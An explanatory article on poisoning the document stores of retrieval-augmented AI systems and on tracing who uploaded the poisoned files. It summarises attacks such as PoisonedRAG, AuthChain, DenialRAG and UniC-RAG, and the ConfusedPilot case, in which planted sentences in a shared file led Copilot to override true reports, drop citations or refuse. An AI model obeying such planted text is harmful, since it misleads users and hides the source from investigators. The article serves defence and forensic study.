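# Poisoned documents in retrieval-augmented AI systems, and tracing who uploaded them

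## How uploaded documents reach an AI system's answers

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method of building question-answering systems. When a user asks a question, the system searches a document store, which holds files and data derived from them, and a language model (an AI system that produces text) answers using the texts retrieved. Companies like the method because a general-purpose model has no access to their contracts, price lists or holiday rules, and because replacing a file costs far less than retraining a model.

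It also means that anyone who can write to the store can change the answers, without touching the model or seeing the user's question. A poisoned text is one that someone plants or alters in the store to do this. An attacker may need very few of them. In an experiment called PoisonedRAG, five per targeted question were usually enough in a store of millions. A company that discovers a wrong answer then has to do both traceback, which is finding the stored texts that caused it, and attribution, which is identifying the account or person that put them there. Traceback is mostly work on the AI system, while attribution depends on login records, permissions and other ordinary office systems, so a company can succeed at one and fail at the other.

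Suppose a kitchen-appliance company has a customer-service assistant that answers from a store of 10,000 files. The real refund policy gives customers 30 days, but somebody adds a file with the same layout and almost the same title that gives them 180. Eric (2026), in *資料投毒與知識庫污染*, a Chinese-language blog post on data poisoning, tested a small working system with nearly the same example, also changing 30 days to 180. In both versions, the poisoned text is an ordinary policy with one wrong number and no hidden commands to the model, so a filter that looks for suspicious instructions would find nothing.

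### Poisoning a store and poisoning a model

The term "poisoning" was in use before RAG and usually referred to training data. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) argue in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* that the term is too vague on its own, because the poisoned object can be a training set, a retrieval store, an agent's memory or a monitoring log.

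The difference matters a great deal for tracing. During training, a developer adjusts billions of numerical weights to fit a huge body of text. A poisoned training document spreads its influence over those weights, and deleting the document afterwards does not change them. Vectra AI's *Data poisoning*, a guide from a security company, says the working remedy is expensive retraining on verified clean data. A small number of documents can be enough to poison training too. The guide cites a 2025 experiment in which 250 documents compromised models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the planted behaviour was only to produce gibberish.

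Poisoning a document store changes the model's input without changing its weights. The system can copy the poisoned text into the input word for word from the time it indexes the file until the last copy leaves the index. The attack is quicker to carry out because the attacker doesn't have to wait for a training run. An investigator can also look for a specific passage that someone wrote in a specific place.

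The current Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026) from OWASP, an open-source security community, covers poisoning of both training data and retrieved documents under LLM05:2026, Data and Model Poisoning. LLM09:2026, Vector and Embedding Weaknesses, covers the search layer, where attackers can also poison retrieval results, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists the two kinds of poisoning separately, as Training Data Poisoning (AML.T0020) and RAG Poisoning (AML.T0070).

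### One file, from upload to answer

*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the path into six stages, from the external source to the delivered response. The planted refund policy passes through all six and loses information about its uploader along the way.

**Upload.** Someone logs in and puts the file into a shared folder. The file-sharing service logs the account name, the time, the network address and often the type of device, which is about as much information as the company will ever have on the uploader. The file also has properties such as an author name and a creation date, but these are weak evidence because the word processor fills them in and anyone can edit them. RAND's *Data Provenance* relays advice that tracking of a document's origin typically begins at ingestion, the point where a system collects its data. Creating a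 provenance record (data stating where a document came from, who submitted it, when, and what has changed since) takes one extra database entry at upload. If nobody creates one, tracing the document later could take weeks of searching through other logs.

During text extraction, a program called a parser turns the file into plain text. This usually removes fonts, comments and tracked changes, and often the author property, but tends to keep the file name and page numbers. The uploader's account name is in the upload log rather than the file, so another program has to fetch it and attach it to the text.

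In many companies, a scheduled job copies new files from the shared folder into the RAG system overnight. The job runs under a service account, which is an account for a program, so every later record lists the job as the writer and all 10,000 files appear to have the same uploader.

**Chunking.** The system cuts the text into chunks, short pieces that it stores and retrieves separately. If an average file gives 12 chunks, the appliance company has about 120,000. The planted policy is short and adds three, one of which contains the 180-day sentence. Each chunk normally gets an identifier and the name of its parent file. The designer decides whether to include the file's version number too. Without it, a chunk can remain in storage after its file is replaced, and the current file with that name may no longer contain the sentence.

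**Embedding.** A second, smaller model converts each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers (often around a thousand) representing the text, so that similar texts lie close together. A common measure of closeness between a question *q* and a chunk *c* is the cosine of the angle between their lists:

similarity(*q*, *c*) = (*q* · *c*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*c*‖)

The numerator multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and the denominator removes the effect of their lengths. The embedding is computed only from the text, so if the head of customer service and an intruder upload the same paragraph, both copies get the same numbers, and no analysis of those numbers can show who uploaded which copy.

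The system stores each chunk as a database row containing an identifier, an embedding, the chunk's text and some optional fields. One of those fields could hold the uploader's account. In a basic set-up, it holds a file path instead, and the row's timestamp records when the chunk was indexed, which may be hours or months after the upload.

The company now has two collections, the files in the folder and the searchable copy in the database, and probably calls both by the same name. Eric's experiment tested what happens when they differ by querying one policy five times in each of four states: clean, poisoned, poisoned version revoked but index not rebuilt, and revoked with the index rebuilt. When the poisoned version had been revoked in the register of sources but the index was still old, all five queries returned the 180-day text. After the rebuild, none did. The experiment used only one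 document and a retriever that matched words and returned a single chunk, so it shows how this can happen but not how often it happens in companies. A failed rebuild job or a slow cache has the same effect, even without an attacker. Someone tracing an answer could then open the folder, find the correct policy, and wrongly conclude that the model made up the number.

**Retrieval.** A customer asks how long they have to return a blender. The retriever, the component that picks the *K* chunks most similar to the question, embeds the question and compares it with the stored chunks. With *K* = 5, the planted chunk has to score higher than all but four of the 120,000 others. Few of those are about refunds, so it has little close competition. The similarity score does not depend on who wrote a chunk unless the designer adds a rule for that. A careful operator logs the identifiers of the five chunks.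 Many operators save only the question and the answer, and so lose the most useful clue for tracing a poisoned document.

The system pastes the five chunks and the question into one input, and the model writes a reply. The customer reads "180 days" and may see a link to a file called "Refund policy (updated)", but the uploader's name doesn't appear anywhere.

### Four ways to write to the store

So far the planted file has arrived through an ordinary upload, but attackers have other options. MITRE separates break-ins from abuse of the normal ingestion process, and dividing each of these further helps with tracing.

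If the system regularly copies a public source, such as a supplier's website or a wiki, an attacker can poison its documents by editing that source, without any access to the company. Eric mentions websites that an attacker has taken over, and domains that still have a high trust score in the system after changing owners. The appliance company might import warranty and refund terms from a manufacturer's help pages, and the 180-day figure could come from there.

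An even simpler method is to use an ordinary account with upload rights. The attacker could be an employee, a contractor or an outside partner whose editing rights nobody remembered to remove. They don't have to break through any technical barrier, because their permissions allow the upload.

An outsider with a stolen credential (a password, key or token that a system accepts as proof of identity) can do everything its owner can. Vectra AI's guide lists both compromised credentials and service accounts with too many permissions as ways to get write access. A stolen service key can be worse than a stolen password, because a few malicious chunks are hard to notice among the thousands that a program may write each night.

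Finally, someone can change the database directly, either as an administrator or through a flaw in the software around it. They can add a row, or replace "30" with "180" in an existing chunk. No poisoned file exists in this case, and the original document in the folder is still correct, so inspecting it won't reveal the change.

What the logs contain varies between products and settings, but the usual pattern is this:

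| Route | What the company's logs usually contain | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Copied public source | The address that the crawler fetched, the time, and the crawler's own service account | Who edited the source; that record, if it exists, is on someone else's server |
| Ordinary account | Account, time, file name, network address | Whether the upload was malicious, mistaken or routine |
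| Stolen credential | The same entries, under the victim's name | Whether the owner or a thief was at the keyboard |
| Direct database change | Possibly nothing; with auditing on, a database account and the command | Which person was behind that database account |

A change may leave no record. PostgreSQL, a widely used database that can store embeddings with an extension, does not log individual commands by default. Even when an operator turns logging on, the whole application often uses one database account, so the log may not show who initiated a change. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang also list insiders with privileged access to both data stores and logs among the attackers they consider. Such a person may be able to change the policy and then delete the entry that records it.

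The main log entries for an upload are identical whether the account's owner or someone with stolen credentials made it. Only surrounding details, such as an unfamiliar address, a new device or a login at four in the morning, can distinguish the two cases. Replacing the credential with a new one, called rotation, blocks further use of the stolen copy but doesn't help show who made the earlier entries.

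### The six links of a full trace

A full trace has to establish six things: the answer, the text that caused it, the document that held the text, the write event that put it there, the account that made the write, and the person who was using the account. Each needs its own evidence because the records are in different systems and can be wrong separately. Even a perfect upload log is useless if the investigator has traced the answer to the wrong text. If an investigator is 90% sure of each of the five steps connecting these things, and errors at different steps are independent, the chance that the whole trace is right is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, which is a poor basis for dismissing someone.

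Research has concentrated on the poisoning attack itself. Of the 64 papers on attacks that Xu and colleagues reviewed, 42 cover attacks that begin with poisoned content in the store. Of the 56 papers on defences, only four focus mainly on the integrity of the store or on tracing failures back to it. Two of those four trace a bad output to the passages responsible, and the other two deal with provenance. Methods for tracing a passage to an account, and then to a person, come mostly from conventional security work unrelated to language models.

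In the refund case, a customer complains that the company rejected a return made after 100 days, although the assistant's answer had given a limit of 180. The trace begins with that answer, so the company needs the saved conversation and its timestamp. Asking the assistant again may not reproduce the answer, because the model's output is partly random and the document store may have changed since.

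The investigator next checks the text the model received. The retrieval log lists five chunks for that conversation, including one with the 30-day rule and another with the 180-day rule. The presence of the 180-day rule doesn't prove that it caused the answer, because a third chunk might describe a 180-day warranty and the model might have taken the number from there. So the investigator runs the question twenty times with the suspect chunk and twenty times without it. If "180 days" appears in nearly all of the first set and none of the second, that is strong evidence that the suspect chunk caused the answer.

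The chunk's record points to a **document**, "Refund policy (updated)". The investigator still has to check that this file contains the sentence and is the version the system indexed. If the system saved a hash at ingestion, the investigator can use it to check the version. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes. Names and dates attached to the text prove little, because an attacker may be able to forge them. In a technique MITRE calls False RAG Entry Injection, an attacker hides a fake document inside an ordinary entry so that the model treats it as a separate search result, possibly with a forged title, author and creation date.

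The shared folder's log shows two candidates for the **write event**, an upload at 22:41 on 3 March and an edit nine days later. If the file originally contained 30 days, the edit introduced the incorrect 180 and the uploader did nothing wrong. Investigators can determine this only from saved versions. Here the first version already contains 180, so the upload is the event to investigate.

The RAG system's records list the overnight copying job as the account, which is accurate but doesn't identify who uploaded the file. The log of the folder that the job copies from shows a buyer's account in the purchasing department. A digital signature on the file would have added evidence about who approved it, but the company doesn't use digital signatures.

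The remaining link is the **person**. The buyer denies everything. The login came from a network address the account had never used, and travel records show the buyer was on a plane at 22:41. If several colleagues had shared the password, the company would have a short list of suspects, but only the buyer had it, so somebody most likely stole it. The company can prove the other five links but cannot name anyone.

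## PoisonedRAG: five planted texts among millions

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, described what they call the first knowledge corruption attack on RAG. With five planted texts per targeted question, the attack made the system give the attacker's chosen answer about 90% of the time. They published the paper at USENIX Security, an academic conference, in 2025. The papers on three later attacks, AuthChain, UniC-RAG and DenialRAG, use it as a baseline.

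The attacker starts with a list of target questions and picks a false answer for each. In one of the paper's examples, the false answer names Tim Cook as the head of OpenAI. The attacker can add texts to the store but cannot read the texts already there or query the system's language model. The attack success rate is the share of target questions that get the false answer.

### One part for the retriever, one for the model

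To succeed, a planted text must be among the *K* chunks that the retriever picks for the target question (the retrieval condition) and must then lead the model to the false answer (the generation condition). Zou and colleagues check the generation condition by giving a model only the planted text, reasoning that a text that works alone is more likely to work alongside others.

It is easy to meet one condition and fail the other. A copy of the question is as similar to the question as a text can be, but it contains no answer. A convincing false paragraph may share few words with the question and lose its place to better matches. PoisonedRAG therefore builds each planted text *P* from two parts, joined end to end:

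*P* = *S* ⊕ *I*

Part *I* contains the false claim, and part *S* gets the text retrieved. The attacker first has a language model write *I*, about 30 words supporting the false answer. A model then answers the target question using only those words. If it doesn't give the false answer, the attacker generates a new version. Producing a version that worked took 1.2 to 2.7 attempts on average, depending on the question set.

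How the attacker writes *S* depends on what they know about the retriever. An attacker who knows nothing about it uses the target question as *S*. In the refund case, the planted text would be a customer's question about returns, followed by a short paragraph giving 180 days.

Some attackers will know the retriever, because many systems use one that anybody can download. They can search for the *S* that brings the whole text closest to the question *q*:

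*S* = argmax over *S′* of similarity(*f*(*q*), *g*(*S′* ⊕ *I*))

Here *f* and *g* are the parts of the retriever that turn questions and texts into embeddings. The search starts from the question and swaps words, choosing the swaps with the retriever's gradients, which show how the score responds to small changes. It takes about 26 seconds per text and tends to leave a string of odd words at the front.

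Zou and colleagues also planted each part separately. On one set of questions, copies of the question took all five places in the model's input but produced the false answer only 3% of the time, while the false paragraph alone produced it 69% of the time. On another set, the paragraph alone succeeded every time because it was already similar enough to the question to be retrieved. An investigator could catch the simplest version of the attack by searching a store for texts that begin with a user's exact question, but an attacker can sometimes leave the question out without making the attack less successful.

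### What share of the store is five texts?

The experiments used three public collections of questions, each with its own store. Natural Questions has real Google searches with answers in Wikipedia. HotpotQA has questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article, and MS-MARCO has Bing searches and web pages. The researchers attacked 100 questions from each collection, ten at a time, on systems with eight language models, including GPT-4, PaLM 2 and LLaMA-2. Contriever, a public retriever, passed five texts to the language model. Before the attack, the system with PaLM 2 answered 70% to 83% of the questions correctly.

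| Questions | Texts in the store | Five texts as a share | Success without knowing the retriever | Success knowing the retriever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2,681,468 | 1 in 536,000 | 88–97% | 94–99% |
| HotpotQA | 5,233,329 | 1 in 1.05 million | 93–99% | 91–99% |
| MS-MARCO | 8,841,823 | 1 in 1.77 million | 89–96% | 74–93% |

The ranges cover the eight models. With 100 questions, a rate near 90% has a standard error of about three points, so most differences between neighbouring figures mean little. Knowing the retriever gave the attacker little advantage. Zou and colleagues suspect that the word swaps slightly damage the text's meaning, and that a plain copy of the question helps steer both the model and the retriever.

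The success rates are probably a few points too high for some models. A program counted a success whenever the false answer appeared anywhere in the reply. For GPT-4 on Natural Questions, this gave a rate of 97%, while people who read the replies put it at 92%. In one reply, GPT-4 gave the false answer as true "in an alternate universe" and then gave the correct one, and the program counted this as a success.

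Five planted texts are about 0.0002% of the Natural Questions store, but the model receives only five texts, and on average 89% to 100% of those were planted. Making the store bigger therefore does little to prevent the attack, unless the new texts concern the same question. Zou and colleagues repeated the attack on a store of 21 million Wikipedia passages, where five texts are 1 in 4.2 million, and it still succeeded 94% to 100% of the time when the attacker didn't know the retriever.

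The number of planted texts in the model's input matters much more. On Natural Questions, the success rate was 48% with one planted text among the five, 76% with two, 84% with three, 90% with four and 100% with five. Deleting one of five planted texts would therefore probably not solve the problem, since the attack would still succeed about 90% of the time with the other four.

The attack is also hard to notice from outside. The researchers asked the poisoned system 1,000 other questions. When the attacker didn't know the retriever, the system retrieved a planted text for 0.3% of them, and none of the answers changed. A company that tests its assistant with a fixed list of sample questions would probably see nothing wrong. Somebody has to ask the target question and doubt the answer. RAGOrigin, a traceback method, starts from that answer and searches for the texts responsible.

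Zou and colleagues tried some simple defences, none of which was enough:

- Rewording the user's question before the search lowered success from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions and from 91% to 79% on MS-MARCO.
- Filtering by perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model, flagged too many harmless texts. GPT-4 had written the false paragraphs, and they read as normal prose.
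- Removing exact duplicates changed nothing, because every planted text had its own wording.
- Retrieving 50 texts instead of five diluted the planted ones to about 10% of the input. The attack still succeeded 41% of the time on HotpotQA.

### From five texts to one

Five uploads give a company five chances to notice the attack, so later researchers tried attacking with one. In *One Shot Dominance*, Chang, Li and colleagues (2025) first measured how well PoisonedRAG works with a single planted text. Its average success rate across six models fell to 60% on HotpotQA, 56% on Natural Questions and 45% on MS-MARCO. A single false text has to compete with several correct ones that agree with each other, and often with facts the model learned in training.

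Their own attack, AuthChain, deals with these two problems separately. The planted text competes with the other texts by covering every person, place and event in the question and the relations between them, which makes it a complete argument for the false answer. The correct texts often each contain only part of the argument for the right answer. To compete with what the model learned in training, the planted text attributes its claim to a suitable institution and gives it a recent date. With one planted text per question, AuthChain succeeded 87% of the time on HotpotQA, 82% on MS-MARCO and 78% on Natural Questions.

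The appeal to authority makes false texts much more persuasive. Chang and colleagues took 118 questions that GPT-3.5 could answer without any documents, and planted false texts with and without the institutional backing. When three quarters of the documents were correct, the plain false texts persuaded GPT-4o on 2.5% of the questions, while those with an institution and a date did so on 46%. Checking where a document actually came from would remove much of this advantage.

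*DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, August 2026) describes an attack whose planted text names the correct answer, explains why older sources supposedly got it wrong, and repeats the false answer, all within 100 words. The attacker therefore has to know the correct answer as well as the question. Earlier single-text attacks mostly avoided mentioning the correct answer, so as not to remind the model of it. DenialRAG succeeded 86% to 94% of the time on Mistral-7B, a small open model. Removing the denial of the correct answer lowered the success rate by an average of 17 percentage points across four models. Once the planted text was in the input, adding correct texts had little effect. With 19 other passages around it, the attack still succeeded 93% of the time on Mistral-7B.

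The change from five texts to one has mixed effects on tracing. An investigator has only one document to find and one write event to explain, and deleting that document ends the attack. But the investigator can't compare several uploads for a common time, address or style, and an account with one odd upload looks much less suspicious than an account with five.

### One hundred texts for thousands of questions

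All these attacks need separate planted texts for each question, so attacking 2,000 questions would take 10,000 texts with PoisonedRAG and 2,000 with AuthChain. *UniC-RAG* (Geng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), by a team that includes two of PoisonedRAG's inventors, reduced the number to 100, or one text for every 20 questions.

UniC-RAG groups similar target questions and writes one text per group. It starts each group with a random question, then repeatedly adds the remaining question most similar to the group until the group is full. The groups are equal in size because one text cannot be close to too many different questions. An ordinary clustering method put more than 25 questions into each of two groups, and the texts for those groups succeeded only 52% of the time. For each group, the attacker then searches for the *S* with the highest average similarity to all its questions, which requires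 knowing the retriever.

The paper's headline result is over 90% success with 100 planted texts and up to 2,000 questions. In its main comparison, which used 500 questions and stores of 3.7 to 47.8 million texts, success averaged 81% and exceeded 90% only on HotpotQA. On the largest store, a copy of Wikipedia, success was 68% with five retrieved texts and 77% with 20. Retrieving more texts helps this attacker because it gives the 100 planted texts more chances to be retrieved.

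UniC-RAG needs so few texts because each one carries an instruction to the model, such as to show a certain link or refuse to answer, and the same instruction suits every question. A false refund period answers only questions about refunds, so the result doesn't show that an attacker could plant 2,000 separate false facts with 100 texts. UniC-RAG's texts are also easier to detect than the altered refund policy, because a filter can look for suspicious instructions. If one text causes trouble in 20 conversations, a company that keeps retrieval logs can also look for the chunk that those conversations have in common.

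### Filtering and voting

Once a planted text is in the store, a company can still try to limit its effect between retrieval and answer. RobustRAG does this by voting: it divides the retrieved texts into groups, has the model answer from each group separately, and combines the answers. If every group is a single text and *K* is 5, one planted text determines one vote in five and should be outvoted, but five planted texts determine every vote. Voting therefore depends on most of the retrieved texts being correct, which isn't guaranteed even when most texts in the store are.

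TrustRAG instead sorts the retrieved texts into clusters and filters out texts that seem to conflict with the others or with the model's own knowledge. InstructRAG prompts the model to examine the retrieved texts critically, and AstuteRAG has it reconcile them with what it learned in training.

Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested 13 attacks and seven defences under the same conditions. Their PoisonedRAG runs used five planted texts per question and GPT-4o-mini as the answering model. On Natural Questions, TrustRAG reduced the attack's success from 62% to 5%. Zhurekbay and colleagues used the same dataset, retriever and answering model but planted only one text, and TrustRAG reduced PoisonedRAG's success only from 49% to 43%. TrustRAG probably worked better against five texts because texts making the same false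 claim form an obvious cluster, which a single text can't do. The two teams also chose their questions and scored answers differently, but these differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

RobustRAG did better against single texts, as expected from the voting argument. On Natural Questions with Mistral-7B, it cut DenialRAG's success rate from 89% to 17% and AuthChain's from 87% to 20%. On HotpotQA with the same model, the success rates of all five attacks tested fell from 57–94% without a defence to 34–39%. Since such different attacks ended up with nearly the same success rate, part of that rate probably comes from the questions or the scoring rather than the planted texts.

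A lower attack success rate does not necessarily mean more correct answers. In the benchmark, RobustRAG halved PoisonedRAG's success on Natural Questions, from 62% to 31%, but only 43% of the answers were correct, against 82% for the undefended system before any attack. About a quarter of the answers were neither correct nor what the attacker wanted. Zhurekbay and colleagues report only the attacker's success for each defence, so a system that refused every question would get a perfect score. The success rates in a test on UK building regulations, where poisoning worked less often, also did not show refusals separately.

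AstuteRAG's effectiveness can depend heavily on the model. On Natural Questions, it cut DenialRAG's success rate from 69% to 8% with GPT-5.2, but only from 89% to 77% with Mistral-7B, and with DeepSeek-V4-flash the rate rose from 60% to 62%. Companies have a more basic problem, because defences that compare documents with what the model learned in training can't check facts it never learned, such as an appliance company's refund period. These experiments used public facts, so they didn't test this case.

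In their benchmark, Zhang and colleagues also found a much simpler protection, adding more correct texts about the question. In the original Natural Questions store, the system typically retrieved only one correct text per question, so the planted ones had little competition. When they added five correct texts per target question, PoisonedRAG's success rate dropped from 62% to 11%, and with 30 it dropped to 3%. CorruptRAG-AK, an attack that presents the correct answer as outdated, held up better, dropping from 88% to 50% with five added texts and to 20% with 30.

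These figures somewhat overstate how well a defender would do, because each added text began with the exact target question, as in PoisonedRAG, and a company doesn't know which question an attacker will choose. Still, a rule that appears in the policy, the help pages and the staff handbook is probably harder for planted texts to override than a rule that appears once, but the company then has to update every copy when the rule changes.

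### How well the results carry over to real systems

PoisonedRAG originally reported a 97% success rate on Natural Questions, but Zhang and colleagues got 62% when they ran its original code. The planted texts still made up almost all of the retrieved text, but they steered the model's answers less often. Part of the difference came from the model that wrote the false paragraphs, since success rose by about 20 points when the researchers replaced GPT-4o-mini with GPT-4.1. They couldn't repeat the original test exactly because it used PaLM 2, which Google had withdrawn. Across ten answering models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-R1, PoisonedRAG's success rate ranged from 54% to 76%.

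Newer models are still vulnerable. Zhurekbay and colleagues tested five attacks, each using a single planted text. The table shows averages over the three question collections for five of the eight models they tested. "Direct instruction" is a planted text containing an instruction to give a particular answer.

| Model | PoisonedRAG, one text | AuthChain | Direct instruction | CorruptRAG-AK | DenialRAG |
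|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 67% | 85% | 49% | 77% | 90% |
| GPT-4o | 34% | 52% | 45% | 46% | 52% |
| GPT-5.2 | 54% | 63% | 94% | 84% | 69% |
| GPT-5.5 | 41% | 38% | 55% | 79% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 43% | 44% | 37% | 52% | 52% |

GPT-5.2 was more vulnerable than the older GPT-4o to all five attacks. GPT-5.5 resisted most of them better than GPT-5.2, but CorruptRAG-AK still succeeded against it 79% of the time. A strong model can reject a false claim about a fact it knows, but a text presented as an update is harder to dismiss because the model can't tell from memory whether the fact has changed since its training. The planted file in the refund case, "Refund policy (updated)", is presented this way, which is plausible because companies do update their policies.

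Another doubtful assumption is that the attacker knows the target question. Its exact wording matters fairly little. Rewording the question lowered PoisonedRAG's success by 6 to 12 points when the attacker didn't know the retriever. It lowered AuthChain's by at most six points in its inventors' tests, and by at most 13 in those of Zhurekbay and colleagues. Earlier conversation matters more. When Chang and colleagues put three rounds of related discussion before the target question, using GPT-3.5, AuthChain's success on HotpotQA fell from 90% to 61%, and that of PoisonedRAG with one text fell from 69% to 27%. Chang and colleagues suggest that the earlier discussion may supply evidence for the correct answer. Zhang and colleagues also found that attacks did worse in conversations. Still, many customers open with a question like "how long do I have to return this?", and they are easier targets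 than those who have already discussed the purchase for five minutes.

The questions in these experiments also have short answers, such as a name, a date or a number. The standard instructions required brief answers, and in the benchmark they ruled out explanations altogether. A model following them has to pick one answer, even when its sources disagree. An assistant that writes a full paragraph could mention both 30 and 180 days, and the customer might then ask a person. The usual scoring program would still count this as a successful attack, because the false number appears in the reply. Success rates on short factual questions are therefore weak evidence about long answers. Zou and colleagues tried one other task, checking whether documents support a claim, and reached a 97% success rate, but that task also ends in a one-phrase verdict.

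The biggest assumption is that the attacker can write to the document store. Zou and colleagues point to Wikipedia, where an earlier study estimated that an attacker could tamper with at least 6.5% of the documents, and they mention insiders as a threat to company stores. But the experiments begin with the planted texts already in the store, so the published success rates apply only after an attacker has got that far. If an attacker has a 10% chance of getting a text into a store, and the text then works 90% of the time, the chance of a false answer is 9%.

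None of these papers estimates the first number for a company. Their planted texts didn't pass through a login, a shared folder or a permission check, so the experiments had no uploader to identify. Chang and colleagues list private stores with strict access controls as an open question. In an ordinary office, the answer depends largely on who can share a file with whom.

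## Microsoft 365 Copilot: one employee's shared file

In many offices, an attacker can get a file into an AI assistant's document store without breaking in, because the assistant searches the same shared folders that the staff use. *ConfusedPilot* (RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues, 2024) tested how an employee with ordinary file-sharing rights could affect the answers a colleague gets from Copilot for Microsoft 365. This assistant answers from a company's emails, chats and files, including those in SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing service. The team, from the University of Texas at Austin and the data-security company Symmetry Systems, presented the work at the hacker conference DEF CON in 2024.

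One shared file was enough to make Copilot answer from a false sales report instead of the true one. Adding another sentence removed the link to the false file from Copilot's answers. Copilot also kept using the file for a short time after its owner deleted it.

### The confused deputy problem

A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into doing something the program has permission to do but they don't. Norm Hardy, a programmer, described the problem in 1988 with a story about a compiler, a program that turns code into runnable software. The compiler had permission to write to a folder that also held billing records, and users could name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the billing file, and the compiler overwrote records that the user had no right to change.

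Copilot reads with the permissions of the person asking. According to Microsoft, its index shows a result only to a user who already has access to the content, so an employee can't simply ask Copilot for the director's private files. But the employee can share a file with the director, and Copilot may retrieve it when the director asks a question. The model can't reliably distinguish the director's request from instructions the employee wrote in the file, so it may follow both.

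The permission checks work correctly here, because the director has access to the shared file. These checks control only who can read a file, so they don't prevent an attack that depends on who wrote it.

### What each shared file did

The researchers invented a clothing company with three employees. Alice, a regional sales manager, writes a report showing that jacket sales rose by 25% to 65% in three regions. Bob, the executive sales director, asks Copilot about those sales. Eve, a saleswoman under Alice, shares a false report saying that sales fell and that the company is closing its operations in the region.

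Eve's first attempt failed because Copilot gave Bob both sets of claims and linked to both files. He would probably have noticed the conflict and asked Eve about it. The false file met PoisonedRAG's retrieval condition but did not keep the true file's claims out of the answer, so Eve needed to add sentences addressed to the assistant.

| Eve's file | Copilot's answer to Bob | What the citation revealed |
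|---|---|---|
| False report only | Both reports | Links to both files |
| With a claim to override other documents | Only the false report | A link to Eve's file |
| With a further request for anonymity | Only the false report | No link |
| With a confidentiality notice as well | A refusal to answer | No link |
| False report, deleted before Bob asked | Only the false report, for a short time | A dead link |

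The overriding claim worked at the beginning, middle or end of the file. It also made the attack easy to trace, since one click took Bob from the answer to a document with Eve's name on it. The request for anonymity removed that link. Bob could still reject any answer without a link, but then Copilot would be no use to him on this subject. The confidentiality notice blocked Alice's genuine report as well as Eve's, so an employee could use it to stop a manager from getting answers on a whole topic.

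Unlike PoisonedRAG's planted texts, Eve's sentences were fixed phrases that affected the answer to any question on the topic, and she didn't need a language model to write them.

Copilot can also name the wrong author. The project's website, *ConfusedPilot*, describes Copilot crediting false information to another user. In the paper's example with the deleted file, the answer names Alice as the author, but the dead link points to Eve's report. An investigator who relied on the answer's wording would start with the wrong employee.

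If Bob believes the answer and copies it into a planning memo, Copilot can retrieve the memo even after Eve deletes her file. The upload log correctly shows that Bob wrote the memo, but he did so in good faith. To trace the figures to Eve, the investigator has to find Bob's earlier conversation with Copilot.

These tests show that the attacks can work, but not how often, because the paper reports delays rather than success rates. Some details of its examples are also inconsistent. Several of the printed answers combine Alice's revenue figures with Eve's falling percentages, so either Copilot mixed the reports or the researchers retyped the answers loosely. In the example with the deleted file, Copilot leaves out Alice's report even though there is no overriding claim, whereas it did not leave the report out in the failed attempt. The exact wording of the answers is therefore weaker evidence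 than the general effects.

To measure the delays, the researchers put 100 to 500 genuine documents on a topic into SharePoint and added 1% or 10% as many false ones. They then repeated one question until the answer changed. The overriding claim took effect after 74 seconds in the smallest test and 406 in the largest. Removing the citation took 213 to 687 seconds, and causing a refusal took 284 to 712. If an overriding file was already active, the other two attacks took 38 to 138 seconds.

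Because of this delay, an investigator can treat a file uploaded ten seconds before the first wrong answer as an unlikely cause. An older file is harder to rule out, because it may have gone unretrieved for months until somebody asked a relevant question.

### Poison that survives deletion

Copilot's index can keep a deleted file's text until the next update. RoyChowdhury and colleagues measured how long Copilot went on using it:

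| Action | Eve's false report | A genuine document |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting the whole file | 42 seconds | 164 seconds |
| Removing only the relevant text | 74 seconds | 183 seconds |

A minute or two is short, and these figures come from a small test site in 2024. But an attacker who knows when Bob prepares his monthly plan could share the file that morning and delete it after he has read the answer, leaving him with a false number and a broken link.

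Bob can't identify the attacker from a dead link, as the researchers conclude, but an administrator may be able to. SharePoint normally keeps deleted files recoverable for 93 days, and its activity log can show who uploaded and deleted them. The attacker's deletion of the file is also suspicious, particularly if it came soon after the answer.

The same delay can expose secrets. If someone shares a confidential file by mistake, Copilot could index it before they correct the error, and may still use its contents afterwards in an answer to someone who should not have had access. If nobody opened the file before the correction, the company may think that nobody saw the contents.

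In other systems, the index may not update by itself. In Eric's refund-policy test, all five queries still retrieved the revoked 180-day version until the index was rebuilt. In the test's scenario, that version came from an outside editor and nobody had reviewed it. The test had 20 runs, five in each of its four states.

Twenty runs provide very little evidence of how common this is. Even if the five runs after the revocation had been independent, five out of five would be consistent with a true rate as low as 55%, at 95% confidence. The retrieval results weren't independent. Each run gave the language model a different random seed, but the retriever was deterministic and searched the same index every time, so it had to return the same text, and Eric in effect observed each state only once.

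The test suggests what a clean-up should include. Eric's checklist starts with revoking the source and marking everything derived from it as invalid. The operator then rebuilds the index, repeats a fixed question to confirm that the old version no longer comes up, and checks caches, replicas and backups, since an old backup can bring the poisoned text back months later. Documents like Bob's memo need a separate search because they are new files, which a rebuilt index would include again.

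An operator should save the poisoned chunk, its identifier and its timestamps before rebuilding the index. Rebuilding destroys the old index, which may be the only evidence of what the model received.

### Microsoft's response and the audit log

Microsoft contacted the researchers after the DEF CON presentation, according to Mandy (2024) in *ConfusedPilot*, an article from Symmetry Systems. Mandy mentions no specific fix. The article recommends stricter upload rights, regular checks of stored documents and tools for managing data security. Symmetry Systems is a data-security company, so it has an interest in recommending such tools.

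On their website, the researchers mainly blame companies that set up access controls badly, but in the paper they also blame the design, in which retrieved text and instructions reach the model as one string. The design explanation fits the experiment better, because Eve only had to share a file with two colleagues, as employees routinely do. Stricter permissions would reduce the number of possible attackers but would not stop someone whose job requires sharing reports.

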